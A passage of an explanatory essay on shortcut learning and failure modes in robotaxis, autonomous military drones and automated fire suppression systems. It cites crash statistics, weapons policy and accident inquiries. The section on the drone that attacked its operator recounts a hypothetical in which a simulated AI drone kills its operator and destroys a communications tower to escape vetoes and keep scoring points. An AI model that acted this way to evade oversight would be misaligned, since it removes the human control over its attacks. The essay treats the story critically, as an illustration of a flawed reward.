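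The errors also came in groups, with five cars on one day in Phoenix, seven on one day in the Bay Area and three on 9 November. Human drivers make mistakes at roadworks too, but a confusing layout rarely misleads seven drivers from a fleet of a few thousand on the same day. This clustering is good evidence that the cars share a fault, whichever explanation is right.

### Crash rates compared with human drivers

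Waymo's overall safety record looks much better than these errors suggest. The company reported no crashes with serious or fatal injuries in 67 million miles (108 million km) of driving in Los Angeles, according to the Los Angeles Times article *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026). Waymo calculated that human drivers would have had 11 serious-injury crashes over the same distance.

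The difference is very unlikely to be luck. If the expected number were 11 and the crashes were independent, the chance of having none would be e⁻¹¹, or about 1 in 60,000. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, a result of zero is compatible with an expected number of up to about 3, so Waymo's rate would be at most 3/11, or 27 percent, of the human rate. This assumes that the benchmark of 11, which Waymo calculated itself, is right.

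Government data for 2026 appear to include one suspected serious injury among Waymo's 186 crashes in Los Angeles County, since the newspaper puts the share at under 1 percent. Waymo's total may stop at an earlier date, or the company may classify that crash differently. Even with that crash included, the rate would be far below the benchmark.

Total crash rates are harder to compare with those of human drivers than serious-injury rates, because most Waymo crashes are so minor that human drivers would probably not report them. Serious injuries are more likely to reach official records whoever was driving. Waymo's reported rate for all crashes fell from about 57 per million miles in 2023 to fewer than six in 2026. The Waymo car was standing still in 82 of the 186 crashes, so the count includes many collisions that it could hardly have caused.

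Matthew Raifman, who studies autonomous vehicles at the University of California, Berkeley, considers them "likely quite safer than human drivers for most driving conditions", but only in the places where they are allowed to operate today. Safety figures for human drivers need to come from the same roads, at similar times and in similar weather, or the comparison will favour whichever driver had the easier trips. Sceptics quoted alongside Raifman say that companies have an incentive to underreport or misclassify incidents. Waymo's results also don't apply to companies that use other sensors and software.

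The human benchmark covers all drivers, including drunk and exhausted ones. It is appropriate for estimating how many injuries robotaxis prevent if they replace average driving. A passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a careful friend would want a comparison with sober, attentive drivers, which is a higher standard.

### A low average with a systematic error

When Waymo announced the school bus recall, it also said that its cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers (Bloomberg Government, *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents*, 2025). The cars can have a low average crash rate and still make errors around school buses, because the average depends mostly on common situations and the errors occur in rare ones.

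Suppose, using invented figures, that human drivers and robotaxis each drive 100 million miles a year and encounter 2,000 closed freeway lanes. At the human rate in Los Angeles, human drivers would have about 16 serious-injury crashes over that distance.

| | Human drivers | Robotaxis |
|---|---|---|
| Serious-injury crashes in ordinary driving | 16 | 3 |
| Chance of entering a closed lane | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
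| Closed lanes entered | 0.2 | 20 |
| Serious-injury crashes there, at one per 50 entries | 0.004 | 0.4 |
| Total serious-injury crashes | 16.0 | 3.4 |

The robotaxis have 79 percent fewer serious crashes overall than human drivers, but they are 100 times as dangerous to someone working behind the cones. If the service expanded and its cars encountered ten times as many closed lanes over the same total distance, serious crashes at closed lanes would rise from 0.4 to 4. The total would be about 7 crashes, still less than half the figure for human drivers, but a single fault would cause more than half of them.

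Crash statistics may also not reveal the error for a long time. None of the 11 freeway entries in October and November caused a collision, but that is weak evidence that they were safe. Even if each entry had a 24 percent chance of causing a collision, there would be about a 5 percent chance that none of the 11 did. The evidence is weaker still because several cars made the error in the same place on the same day, so the entries were not independent trials.

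How driverless cars compare with human drivers can also vary by type of error. Five human drivers passed the same school bus in Austin that the Waymo car passed, and Waymo's safety board looked at how often people pass school buses illegally before deciding on that recall. To show that its cars do better, Waymo would need to publish violations per school bus encountered, for its own cars and for human drivers on the same routes.

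California's restriction targets a specific error rather than average performance. It prevents Waymo's cars from encountering closures on freeways but still lets them carry passengers on surface streets. The DMV will reconsider once the company provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. Until then, the cars will still encounter closures on surface streets, where lower speeds give them more time to stop but pedestrians are more common.

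## Target selection in military drones

A driverless car hurts people when its software fails to avoid them, but an armed drone is meant to hit something, so a wrong label can make it attack the wrong person. The danger of a shortcut therefore depends on how much of the target selection people leave to the software.

### What makes a weapon autonomous

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects a target and applies force to it without human intervention. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* explains that the user of such a weapon does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the exact time and place of the strike. The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), has almost the same definition, covering weapons that "can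 select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A weapon still counts as autonomous if an operator is watching and can stop it.

Most of the AI-guided drones in Ukraine fall outside this definition and are semi-autonomous under the directive. An operator finds a vehicle on the screen and marks it, and the software steers the drone for the last few seconds, even if jamming has cut the radio link. The software in a semi-autonomous weapon may track targets, rank them and time the shot, as long as a person has selected the individual targets or a specific group of them.

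Under the directive, a particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific group, but a model of tank is not. An operator selects the target when sending a drone against a column of tanks that a scout has just reported, but the software selects it when the order is to attack any tank of a certain model in a valley.

The hypothetical drone that recognises army trucks by their netting shows why it matters whether an operator or the drone selects the target. If an operator has looked at a truck and marked it, the shortcut can at worst make the drone lose track of it or drift to another vehicle. But a drone searching for army trucks by itself will select the farmer's lorry because of the shortcut.

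Requiring a person to approve a target does not always mean that the person makes the choice, though. Hindustan Times mentions reports by +972 Magazine and the Guardian that two Israeli systems, Lavender and The Gospel, generate and rank targets for people to approve. The Israeli military disputes this and describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. A system that worked as reported would not be an autonomous weapon, but a shortcut could still determine who was ranked highest, and a hurried officer may trust the ranking without checking it.

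### What the law asks of an attacker

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) sets out three judgements that the law of armed conflict requires when choosing a target. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts the underlying principles.

| Judgement | What the attacker must decide | What the label "army truck" leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Whether this is a military objective or a civilian person or object | Who is using the truck now, and whether they are wounded or surrendering |
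| Proportionality | Whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage | Who is nearby, and what destroying this truck would achieve |
| Precaution | How to verify the target and reduce the harm, and whether to call off the attack | Other weapons, other times, and any change since launch |

The label "army truck" is some evidence that an object is a military objective, since most army trucks are. It is almost no help in judging how much an attack would harm civilians, because the truck gets the same label in an empty field and outside a school. It is also almost no help in judging how much the truck's loss would matter to the enemy that day, because that depends on the rest of the battle, which a picture of the truck doesn't show. So even a program that recognised every army truck perfectly would not have made these judgements.

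A fairly accurate recognition program can also fail badly to distinguish military targets from civilian vehicles when military targets are rare. Suppose a valley contains 10 army trucks and 1,000 civilian lorries, and the program recognises 95 percent of the army trucks and mistakes 1 percent of the lorries for them. It will then select about 10 of each as targets. If it also mistakes the 100 lorries parked under shade cloth for army trucks, more than nine in ten of its targets will be civilian.

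Supporters of autonomous weapons answer that the software doesn't have to make legal judgements, because a commander can make them before launch. A commander who knows that only enemy warships are in a stretch of sea can decide that attacking any ship there for the next half hour is lawful. The directive takes this approach. It requires the weapon to finish its attack within a period and an area consistent with the commander's intentions, or else to break off or ask the operator for more input.

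This is a good answer when little can change between launch and strike. On a road used by civilians, a judgement made at launch may be wrong ten minutes later, when a bus has pulled up beside the truck. The drone would have to notice the bus and treat it as a reason to call off the strike, which it cannot do if its training covered only trucks.

### Tanks, clouds and a story without a source

The most widely told story about shortcuts is about a military system for recognising tanks. Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, prominent critics of AI, told a version of it in *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do* (1992). In their version, the army trained an early neural network on photographs of a wood with and without tanks. The network did well on photographs that the researchers had held back, but it failed on a new set taken later. Someone then noticed that all the original photographs with tanks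 were taken on a sunny day and those without tanks on a cloudy day.

The writer Gwern Branwen collected many versions of this story in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*. The versions differ in their details, and none can be traced to a report of the experiment. Branwen found a more likely origin in the recollections of the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, who heard a talk in the 1960s about a network that detected tanks. Fredkin said from the audience that the picture with tanks looked sunny and the one without looked cloudy, so the network might only be distinguishing bright pictures from dim ones. People who retold the story seem to have presented his reasonable guess as a finding.

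If the story were true, it would support the first premise, that a system can pass its tests by using the wrong rule, and the new photographs would show that the rule fails when the weather changes. It would not be evidence that shortcuts cause injuries, because the network controls no weapon and the researchers find its fault before anyone uses it. It would give some reason for confidence in testing, since one more day of photography was enough to expose the shortcut.

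### The drone that attacked its operator

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who was in charge of AI testing and operations for the US Air Force, told a story at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying anti-aircraft missile sites. In his account, a human operator sometimes forbade an attack, so the drone killed the operator in the simulation. After the trainers penalised that, it destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders.

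Newspapers reported this as an experiment. The Air Force denied having run such a simulation, and Hamilton told the society that he had misspoken. He said the story was a thought experiment from outside the military, though he still considered the outcome plausible.

An example with invented numbers illustrates what is plausible about the story. A drone meets ten missile sites worth 10 points each, and the operator vetoes three of the attacks. Obeying earns 70 points, while getting rid of the operator earns 100. A penalty of more than 30 points for harming the operator would make obeying score higher than that, but cutting the radio link would still earn 100 with no penalty. The fault is a proxy objective, because the points reward destroyed sites instead of authorised attacks. The drone in the story identifies the sites correctly, so the fault is not a shortcut in recognition.

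The story leaves out design choices that determine whether training would produce this behaviour. The simulator would have to let the drone attack the operator and the tower, and the drone would have to keep firing when it receives no orders. Requiring authorisation for every attack would remove the incentive to cut the link. A real simulation with the reported result would have shown that training can find such a loophole, but not how often the problem arises or that anyone would deploy the drone, and a thought experiment shows less than that.

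### What radar recognisers learn from the background

Better evidence comes from MSTAR, a public collection of radar images of military vehicles that US defence agencies gathered in the 1990s. Researchers have used it since then to test programs that recognise vehicles. The standard test covers ten vehicle types, with 2,747 training images taken with the radar pointing down at 17 degrees and 2,425 test images taken at 15 degrees.

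Guessing would be right about 10 percent of the time on MSTAR. In *Target Classification Using the Deep Convolutional Networks for SAR Images*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2016) reported 99 percent accuracy with a fairly small network. But the vehicle is only part of each image. The ground around it also reflects radar waves, producing a speckled pattern called clutter, which in MSTAR is correlated with the type of vehicle. A network can therefore reduce its errors by learning what the ground looked like where each vehicle was parked.

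*Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) measures how much networks do this. It uses the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing the credit for a joint result. Each contributor's share is the average difference it makes when added, taken over every possible order of adding the contributors.

As an illustration with invented scores, suppose a network gets 10 percent right with a blank image, 40 percent with only the clutter, 80 percent with only the vehicle, and 99 percent with both. Adding the clutter first gains 30 points, and adding it second gains 19. Its share is the average:

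clutter's contribution = (30 + 19) / 2 = 24.5 points.

The vehicle's share is (70 + 59) / 2 = 64.5 points, and the clutter's share is the remaining 24.5 points of the 89-point gain. The clutter's share would be zero if the network ignored the ground.

Li and colleagues found that clutter contributed to recognition in the networks they tested, by an amount that varied with the network's design. They attribute this to the training and test images having similar clutter textures and a similar contrast between vehicle and ground. In *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis*, Belloni, Balleri and colleagues (2021) compared the vehicle, its radar shadow and the background, and also found that the background affected the network's decisions. The background had more influence than the shadow, even though the shadow carries information about the vehicle's shape.

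These experiments support the first premise for a military task, using radar images of real vehicles. Like the invented netting, the cue comes from how people gathered the pictures. But the experiments don't establish an error rate for a weapon. MSTAR images show single vehicles, and the networks are research models. A network may also react oddly to an image with the vehicle blanked out, because nothing in its training resembled it. Nobody outside the armed forces can say whether the recognisers in current weapons have the same fault, because the test results are secret.

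### Zaporizhzhia, 6 July 2026

On 6 July 2026, about six small Russian fixed-wing drones flew towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, 14 km from the front line. One of them hit the wall of an apartment building next to the station and exploded near people sheltering there. Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii, died of their injuries.

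Ukrainian officers and forensic investigators told The New York Times that the drone had chosen its own target. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarizes the newspaper's investigation, gives their reasons. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and none sent radio signals. Wreckage contained Nvidia Jetson Orin modules, small computers that cost a few hundred dollars. The data on them was unencrypted, so specialists could see the terrain images stored for navigation and the code listing the kinds of object the system had learned to attack.

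According to the investigators' reconstruction, people chose the petrol station and the drone's software selected the target there, most likely the propane tanks. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* adds that the drone failed to get around a building on its way to the tanks.

The deaths had at least three separate causes, and only one of them involves recognition.

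The drone's operators chose to attack a petrol station beside people's homes, and the software only selected propane tanks there. The drone would still count as autonomous under Directive 3000.09, because "propane tanks" describes a class of object, not a specific group that an operator picked out. A petrol station is normally a civilian object, and attacking one is unlawful unless it serves a military purpose at the time. If this one did not, the strike would have been unlawful even if a pilot had flown the drone and hit the tanks precisely.

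The drone may have recognised the tanks correctly and still missed because it failed to steer past a wall, as other guided weapons sometimes do. Vadym Kushnikov of the Kharkiv Aviation Institute says the system was trained in virtual reality, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary*. Simulated streets differ from real ones, so a distribution shift could have contributed to the miss, but no one has shown that it did.

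None of the published accounts mentions any means for the drone to detect bystanders or to turn away because of them. If it had none, the people by the wall did not affect its decision, just as the technician does not affect a decision based on a plant-room loss table that leaves him out. Hitting the tanks could also have killed them, since propane burns and explodes.

Some pilots watching the camera would have turned away, but human control doesn't protect civilians from an operator who intends to attack them. Human Rights Watch, which investigates abuses in war, documented attacks by Russian quadcopters, small drones that people steer by remote control, in the Ukrainian city of Kherson. Drone attacks there killed at least 30 civilians and injured another 483 between May and mid-December 2024. We can't use these figures to work out which kind of drone is more dangerous per flight, because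 nobody has published the number of flights.

Much about the Zaporizhzhia strike remains unproved. The two modules that reporters photographed came from drones that had failed to explode, and The New York Times did not show the wreckage of the one that killed three people. The investigators belong to one side of the war. As Rzeczpospolita points out, a missing antenna would not by itself prove that the drone selected its own target, because a drone could also fly a programmed route without one. The code is stronger evidence, but it shows only what the system could attack, not what it selected that day. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, called the strike the first documented case of its kind by a Russian drone, if the findings hold.

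If the reconstruction is right, the strike supports the third and fourth premises by showing that a learned system's output can determine where a weapon goes, with no later check to stop it. The strike is not evidence of a shortcut, because as far as anyone knows, the software was searching for what its makers intended.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Weapons misidentified targets long before they used machine learning. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot batteries, which fire missiles at incoming aircraft and missiles, shot down two friendly jets. On 23 March, one destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. On 2 April, another destroyed a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot.

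The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry into the Tornado, published in 2004, found several reasons why the Patriot crew fired on it. The Patriot's computer classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar, because its flight path fitted the criteria. Those criteria were very broad, covering missiles from all over the world when only the few that Iraq might have had were relevant. The Tornado's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, was probably not working. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked the wider picture of the airspace. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

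Engineers wrote these criteria by hand, as they did Uber's rule about crosswalks, and both failed much as a shortcut does. The criteria worked well enough on the threats their designers had in mind but misclassified a friendly jet coming in to land. Replacing learned recognition with a written rule therefore does not remove the problem, though investigators can read the rule afterwards.

Supervision did not help much either. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, said in its 2005 report on the Patriot that the system's operation was largely automatic and that its operators were trained to trust the software. It also noted that, with some 41,000 coalition flights and up to 60 Patriot units, a battery could have observed a friendly aircraft on potentially millions of occasions. Two fatal errors in a million would be a rate of one in 500,000, which most recognition software could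 not match, but those two errors killed three people.

The same report lists nine engagements with Iraqi ballistic missiles, of which eight were confirmed successes and one was a probable success. Those missiles arrive too fast for long deliberation, so taking more time over the Tornado would have meant accepting more risk to the troops the Patriot was protecting.

### The case for such weapons and the case against

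The military argument for autonomous drones rests mainly on jamming and speed. Both armies in Ukraine jam radio so heavily that many remotely controlled drones never reach their targets. A drone that operates without a radio link has no link to jam and does not reveal its operator's location. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes the April 2026 revision of US targeting doctrine, which includes a prediction that the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems" and a warning of "serious moral and legal dilemmas". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not currently select or strike targets autonomously.

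Supporters also argue on humanitarian grounds that software does not panic or take revenge, and that its better aim could spare bystanders. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian manufacturer, claims that its target-lock module raises hit rates by a factor of two to five. This figure comes from the seller and applies to targets that a person has chosen. Even if it is accurate, hitting the chosen target more often helps civilians only if the target was chosen correctly.

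Withholding fire is also safer for bystanders than hard braking in traffic, because a drone that is unsure can usually fly on without hurting anyone. The threshold for firing could therefore be set high. But a high threshold also means missing more targets and perhaps losing more of the army's own soldiers, and under the directive, minimising failures does not mean "never engaging targets". Someone therefore has to choose the threshold, and the civilians at risk have no say in that choice.

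*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026), by a former US Army Ranger, defends human judgement. During a long firefight in Afghanistan in 2009, radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all led Ramos to the same conclusion, and he authorised his men to fire. They hit the wrong position, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks AI could have helped by pointing out contradictions in the reports. He still opposes letting it make the decision in ground combat, where a crouching child might be playing, hurt or planting a bomb.

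His own example also counts against his argument, since an experienced leader with several sources still got it wrong. His evidence doesn't establish that AI "structurally cannot" replace human judgement on the ground. Testing that claim would require comparing human and AI error rates in similar fights. But he is right that the surroundings matter. He allows that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little they could mistake for a target. A city street has far more objects that could trigger a shortcut, and many more people who could be hurt by the resulting error.

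Shortcuts are also more dangerous in military drones than in self-driving cars because drones face enemies who routinely use camouflage and decoys. If enemy soldiers learn that a drone picks targets by looking for camouflage netting, they can take the netting off their trucks and leave it somewhere a strike won't hurt them, which may be near civilians.

Some opponents would reject these weapons even if they made fewer mistakes than soldiers, because they believe a person should take responsibility for a decision to kill. Ramos immediately reported his error to his commander and said the decision had been his. After a drone's error, the commander, the programmer and the manufacturer could each blame one of the others. Error rates can't settle this objection, though they still affect how many civilians die.

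### Testing and review in the United States

Directive 3000.09 requires rigorous checks of hardware and software, followed by realistic trials against an adversary who adapts. Testers must look for unexpected behaviour as well as measure performance. Every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon also needs a legal review before the military acquires or modifies it. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I imposes a similar duty on countries that have joined the protocol.

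Many autonomous weapons must also pass a review by three senior officials before formal development and another before they enter service. In the first review, the officials check that the design accounts for risks to anyone who is not a target. In the second, they check that someone will monitor the weapon for changes in its surroundings, input data and use, and that programmers can correct unintended behaviour quickly.

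Several of these rules would help against shortcuts. A weapon approved for open desert needs a new review before it is used in a farming valley if the valley falls outside the earlier approval, which amounts to a check for distribution shift. Personnel must also be able to audit and explain the weapon's technology and data sources. But the directive does not require testers to identify which cues a network relies on, and it sets no maximum error rate. It lists minimum thresholds of risk and reliability among the priorities for research.

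The senior review does not apply to semi-autonomous weapons, or to supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles by attacking equipment such as incoming missiles. A Patriot battery defending troops would probably fall under the second exception, even though the Patriot's record is the clearest example of a supervised weapon selecting the wrong target. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review when the military need is urgent.

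Outsiders cannot easily tell how well the process works. Human Rights Watch (2023) considers the directive an inadequate response to the ethical and legal risks. It also cites a 2019 Congressional Research Service finding that no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review introduced by the first version of the directive in 2012. When Human Rights Watch and other groups asked about this in 2023, an official declined to discuss individual weapons.

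KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The office questioned officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including some that identify targets. Six officials had identified risks in using their systems in the field. Four said their project's requirements did not match the department's guidelines for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system once it was in use. Some of the projects were at an early stage, which may explain some of these gaps. But without monitoring, the military may not discover that a system relies on a shortcut until it has hit the wrong people.

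Meanwhile, the Pentagon is pushing for speed. It plans for a new Autonomous Warfare Command to begin initial operations by October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). In a September 2026 memo, it asked for legal reviews of counter-drone weapons within 10 days of reviewers receiving the necessary information, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The memo also stops the services from repeating a safety review for the same use unless a material change creates a new risk. This saves time without much danger if reviewers count a new landscape or a new kind of bystander as a material change.

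On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December. In a letter to the defence secretary, Senator Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks if the update shortened testing or reduced human judgement. A bill in Congress would put some of the directive's testing rules into law and require the Pentagon to report incidents with autonomous weapons, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. Michael Horowitz, a former official who worked on the 2023 version of the directive, is less worried about the update because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons.

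An unreliable weapon is of little use to the soldiers who depend on it, but they care most about failures that would make them lose a battle or hit their own side. A drone that finds every army truck but also attacks a few farmers' lorries may seem reliable to the unit that launched it.

### The Geneva talks

No treaty specifically covers autonomous weapons. Governments have discussed them in Geneva for 12 years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and restricts or bans particularly cruel or indiscriminate arms. In September 2026 they agreed on a text describing what such weapons are and what limits should apply, which Hindustan Times called a first step towards rules.

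The convention's review conference of 16 to 20 November 2026 ended in a compromise that gives a group of governmental experts two years to draw up an international instrument, Anews reports. The group may recommend making the instrument a binding protocol, but it has no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The UN secretary-general had wanted a treaty concluded by the end of 2026. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible.

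The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and pointed out that 163 states in a UN committee had called for negotiations a month earlier. It wants states to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and to restrict the rest. A ban on unpredictable weapons could cover some weapons that rely on shortcuts. Applying it would require agreement on how to show that a trained system is predictable.

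Enforcement would be even harder, because a drone that follows a person's choice of target and one that chooses its own can have the same airframe, camera and computer, and differ only in their software. In Zaporizhzhia, investigators could examine that software because the Russians had left it unencrypted.

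## Fire suppression and other industrial safety controls

Carbon dioxide is lethal at the concentrations that put out a fire, so an extinguishing system that releases it can kill anyone nearby. Engineers were managing this danger long before anyone considered using a trained program to detect fires. The accidents that happened despite their precautions show where such a program could do harm.

### How a gas system works

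In a conventional gas suppression system, heat or smoke detectors send signals to a control panel. In many installations, one detector only raises an alert, and the panel starts the release sequence after a second detector, usually on a separate circuit, is also triggered. The panel then sounds an evacuation alarm and begins a countdown. Some systems have an abort switch that holds the gas back while someone presses it. When the countdown ends, the panel opens the cylinder valves and gas floods the room through nozzles.

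Requiring two detectors to agree reduces false activations but increases missed fires. Suppose each detector misses 5 percent of fires, and one welding job in ten sets it off. If the detectors fail independently, requiring both cuts false activations to one job in a hundred but raises the share of missed fires to 1 − 0.95² ≈ 10 percent. Two cameras running the same trained program would not fail independently. If the program relies on flickering orange light, both would probably report a welder's torch as a fire.

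According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's 2000 review, *Carbon Dioxide as a Fire Suppressant*, the US standard allows carbon dioxide systems in occupied rooms but calls for alarms and delays so that people can leave. It also requires a lock-out, a device that blocks the discharge, when people who don't know the system are inside. International rules for ships are stricter and mostly forbid automatic release. In a large engine room, the crew first count heads, and the master or chief engineer must approve the release.

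Carbon dioxide puts out a fire mainly by absorbing heat from the flame. The lowest design concentration the EPA lists for these systems is 34 percent. People who breathe the gas at concentrations above 17 percent lose control of their actions, fall unconscious and die within a minute. Any concentration high enough to put out the fire is therefore unsafe for anyone in the room.

A fire that goes undetected can also kill. *Machine Learning Driven Smart Fire Safety Design of False Ceiling* (Khan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes fires that spread through the space above a suspended ceiling, where buildings often have no detectors. One example is the 1981 fire at the Stardust nightclub in Ireland, which killed about 48 people.

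### The accident record

The EPA found records of 62 incidents worldwide in which carbon dioxide systems killed a total of 119 people and injured 152. Of these incidents, 51 had happened since 1975, causing 72 deaths and 145 injuries. The true totals are probably higher, because many organisations did not have to report incidents and it is seldom clear from fire records whether the gas or the fire killed someone.

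These figures don't give the risk per discharge, because the EPA left out the many discharges that hurt nobody. One aluminium company alone had about 600 discharges a year, though many systems in that industry spray gas onto a machine instead of filling a room.

Maintenance on or near the system caused 17 of the 35 incidents for which the EPA lists a cause, while false alarms caused three. A better fire detector would therefore have prevented few of these accidents. The figures also show that people working near the equipment are most at risk, like the technician in the hypothetical plant room. At the Murray Ohio Manufacturing Company, workers installing something near a detector set it off, and the system discharged.

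### Idaho, 1998

On 28 July 1998, thirteen workers at a federal laboratory in Idaho were switching off electrical equipment for maintenance in a building with a carbon dioxide fire suppression system. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Type A Accident Investigation Board Report* (1998), an operator had asked beforehand whether they should physically disconnect the release mechanism, and a colleague had assured him that disabling the release in the control panel's software would be enough.

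Seconds after the workers opened the last of eight circuit breakers, carbon dioxide filled the building without any alarm. Investigators estimated that it made up about 50 percent of the air. The workers could see nothing. Eight of them got out, some by groping along the equipment, and five collapsed inside. Rescuers went in without breathing apparatus because the laboratory had moved it to another building, partly to save money. It was in a van there, behind an electric garage door that would not open because the maintenance had cut that building's power too. One electrician died, and several other workers had life-threatening injuries.

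No AI was involved. The control panel did not learn from examples, and none of the heat detectors had signalled a fire. *Identification of the Specific Mechanism* (1999), a follow-up inquiry by the Idaho National Engineering and Environmental Laboratory, traced the discharge to a design defect in the panel. When the workers cut the mains power, the voltage to the panel's microprocessor briefly fell too low before the batteries took over. The microprocessor then produced stray signals, some of which happened to match the command to release the gas.

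Engineers cut the power to such panels more than 1,000 times, and the release mechanism fired in over 30 of these tests, or about 3 percent. At that rate, a tester who cut the power ten times would have had a 74 percent chance of missing the fault (0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.74). Two US product-approval organisations had passed the panel. The contractor that ran the laboratory carried out the follow-up inquiry, and it had a motive to blame the panel because the federal investigators had found serious faults in its safety management. But two outside laboratories also tested the panels.

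The system should have sounded one alarm 30 seconds before the valves opened and another during a 25-second mechanical delay. The defect bypassed the first alarm, and the second didn't exist because designers had deleted its pressure switches from the drawings in 1971. The building also lacked a valve that the workers could have locked shut.

The accident supports the third and fourth premises of the argument about shortcuts, because a controller's output determined whether people were hurt and nothing blocked that output. The accident does not show whether a trained system would produce such an output.

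### Where fire safety uses machine learning now

Most published uses of machine learning in fire safety give information to people. *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Smart Firefighting*, a project page from the US standards institute NIST, lists three. One program forecasts flashover, when nearly everything in a room catches fire at once, in homes with up to 14 compartments. Another uses reinforcement learning to recommend escape routes as a fire spreads, and a third monitors firefighters' hearts. A wrong escape route could send someone into smoke, but they may still see the smoke and turn back.

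Khan and colleagues trained a program on simulated fires to predict when smoke detectors and sprinklers would activate. Designers could use it to plan a building, and firefighters to forecast how a fire will develop. The program does not operate the sprinklers. According to the researchers, earlier programs of this kind had been validated only in relatively simple scenarios.

Alarm companies are also beginning to use machine learning to separate real fires from nuisance alarms, as the British trade body FIA reports in *How can AI Transform Fire Safety in Homes?* (2025). Andy Speake, who chairs its forum on connected devices, thinks the final decision should stay with people. But he describes software that changes an alarm's sensitivity, for example when a room is dusty. Such software affects whether the alarm sounds even if it never makes the final decision. If it mistook thin smoke for dust,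 it could make the alarm less sensitive as a fire was starting.

There doesn't seem to be a documented case of a learned system that decides by itself when to flood a room with gas, but learned components may already be part of the decision. General Monitors has for years sold an industrial infrared flame detector, the FL4000H, that uses a neural network to tell flames from lookalikes. If an installer connects such a detector to a release panel, its output can help trigger a discharge.

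### False alarms and missed smoke

Cameras are attractive as fire detectors because many buildings already have them. In *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors*, Sandireddy (2026) tested two small public networks, YOLOv8n and YOLOv5s, on 4,306 images from the D-Fire collection. Each network gives a confidence score to anything it marks as fire or smoke, and the alarm sounds if a score reaches the action threshold. The table shows the share of fire or smoke images that each network missed and the share of harmless images that set off an alarm.

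| Threshold | YOLOv8n missed | YOLOv8n false alarms | YOLOv5s missed | YOLOv5s false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.5 | 17.3% | 0.7% | 8.4% | 0.9% |
| Fixed at 0.25 | 4.3% | 2.4% | 2.3% | 2.9% |
| Set to miss at most 5% | 4.8% | 2.3% | 4.9% | 1.4% |
| Set to miss at most 1% | 0.9% | 9.2% | 0.9% | 6.9% |

An owner who replaced one network with the other and left the threshold at 0.5 would double or halve the number of missed fires, probably without knowing it. Sandireddy proposes choosing the threshold using labelled images that were not used to train the network. To miss at most 5 percent of fires, for example, the engineer sets the threshold so that just under 5 percent of the fires in the sample score below it. This works on average if new images resemble the sample, but they may not if the camera, scene or weather changes.

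Lowering the threshold cannot recover every fire. YOLOv8n marked nothing in some of the missed images, so their score was zero. Both networks were also worse at images with smoke but no flames, which is how a smouldering cable would look. With the threshold set to miss at most 5 percent overall, they missed more than 8 percent of these images.

The false alarms included fog, clouds and a warm lamp on a bedroom wall. These errors could come from a shortcut based on colour and brightness, but Sandireddy did not test which features the networks used. Some distant detections counted as false alarms may have been real smoke that nobody had labelled.

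At a false alarm rate of 2 percent, a camera that checked one image a second would make 86,400 checks a day and raise about 1,700 false alarms. This estimate is rough, because D-Fire deliberately includes scenes that resemble fires, and consecutive images from one camera are nearly identical. Still, it shows why designers want a program to look at more than one image. *Attention-Based Spatio-Temporal Approach for Fire and Smoke Detection* (2026), which concerns industrial sites, argues that a single image is not enough to distinguish a fire properly from the sun or a street light.

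A fire detector can avoid many false alarms by waiting to see whether the signs of fire persist. In *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026), the detector alone raised an alarm on 52 percent of harmless video clips. Requiring persistence cut this to 4 percent, and the system still caught 23 of 24 fires. With so few fires, the true detection rate could be as low as about 80 percent. The requirement would also do little to prevent false alarms from a welder who works for ten minutes.

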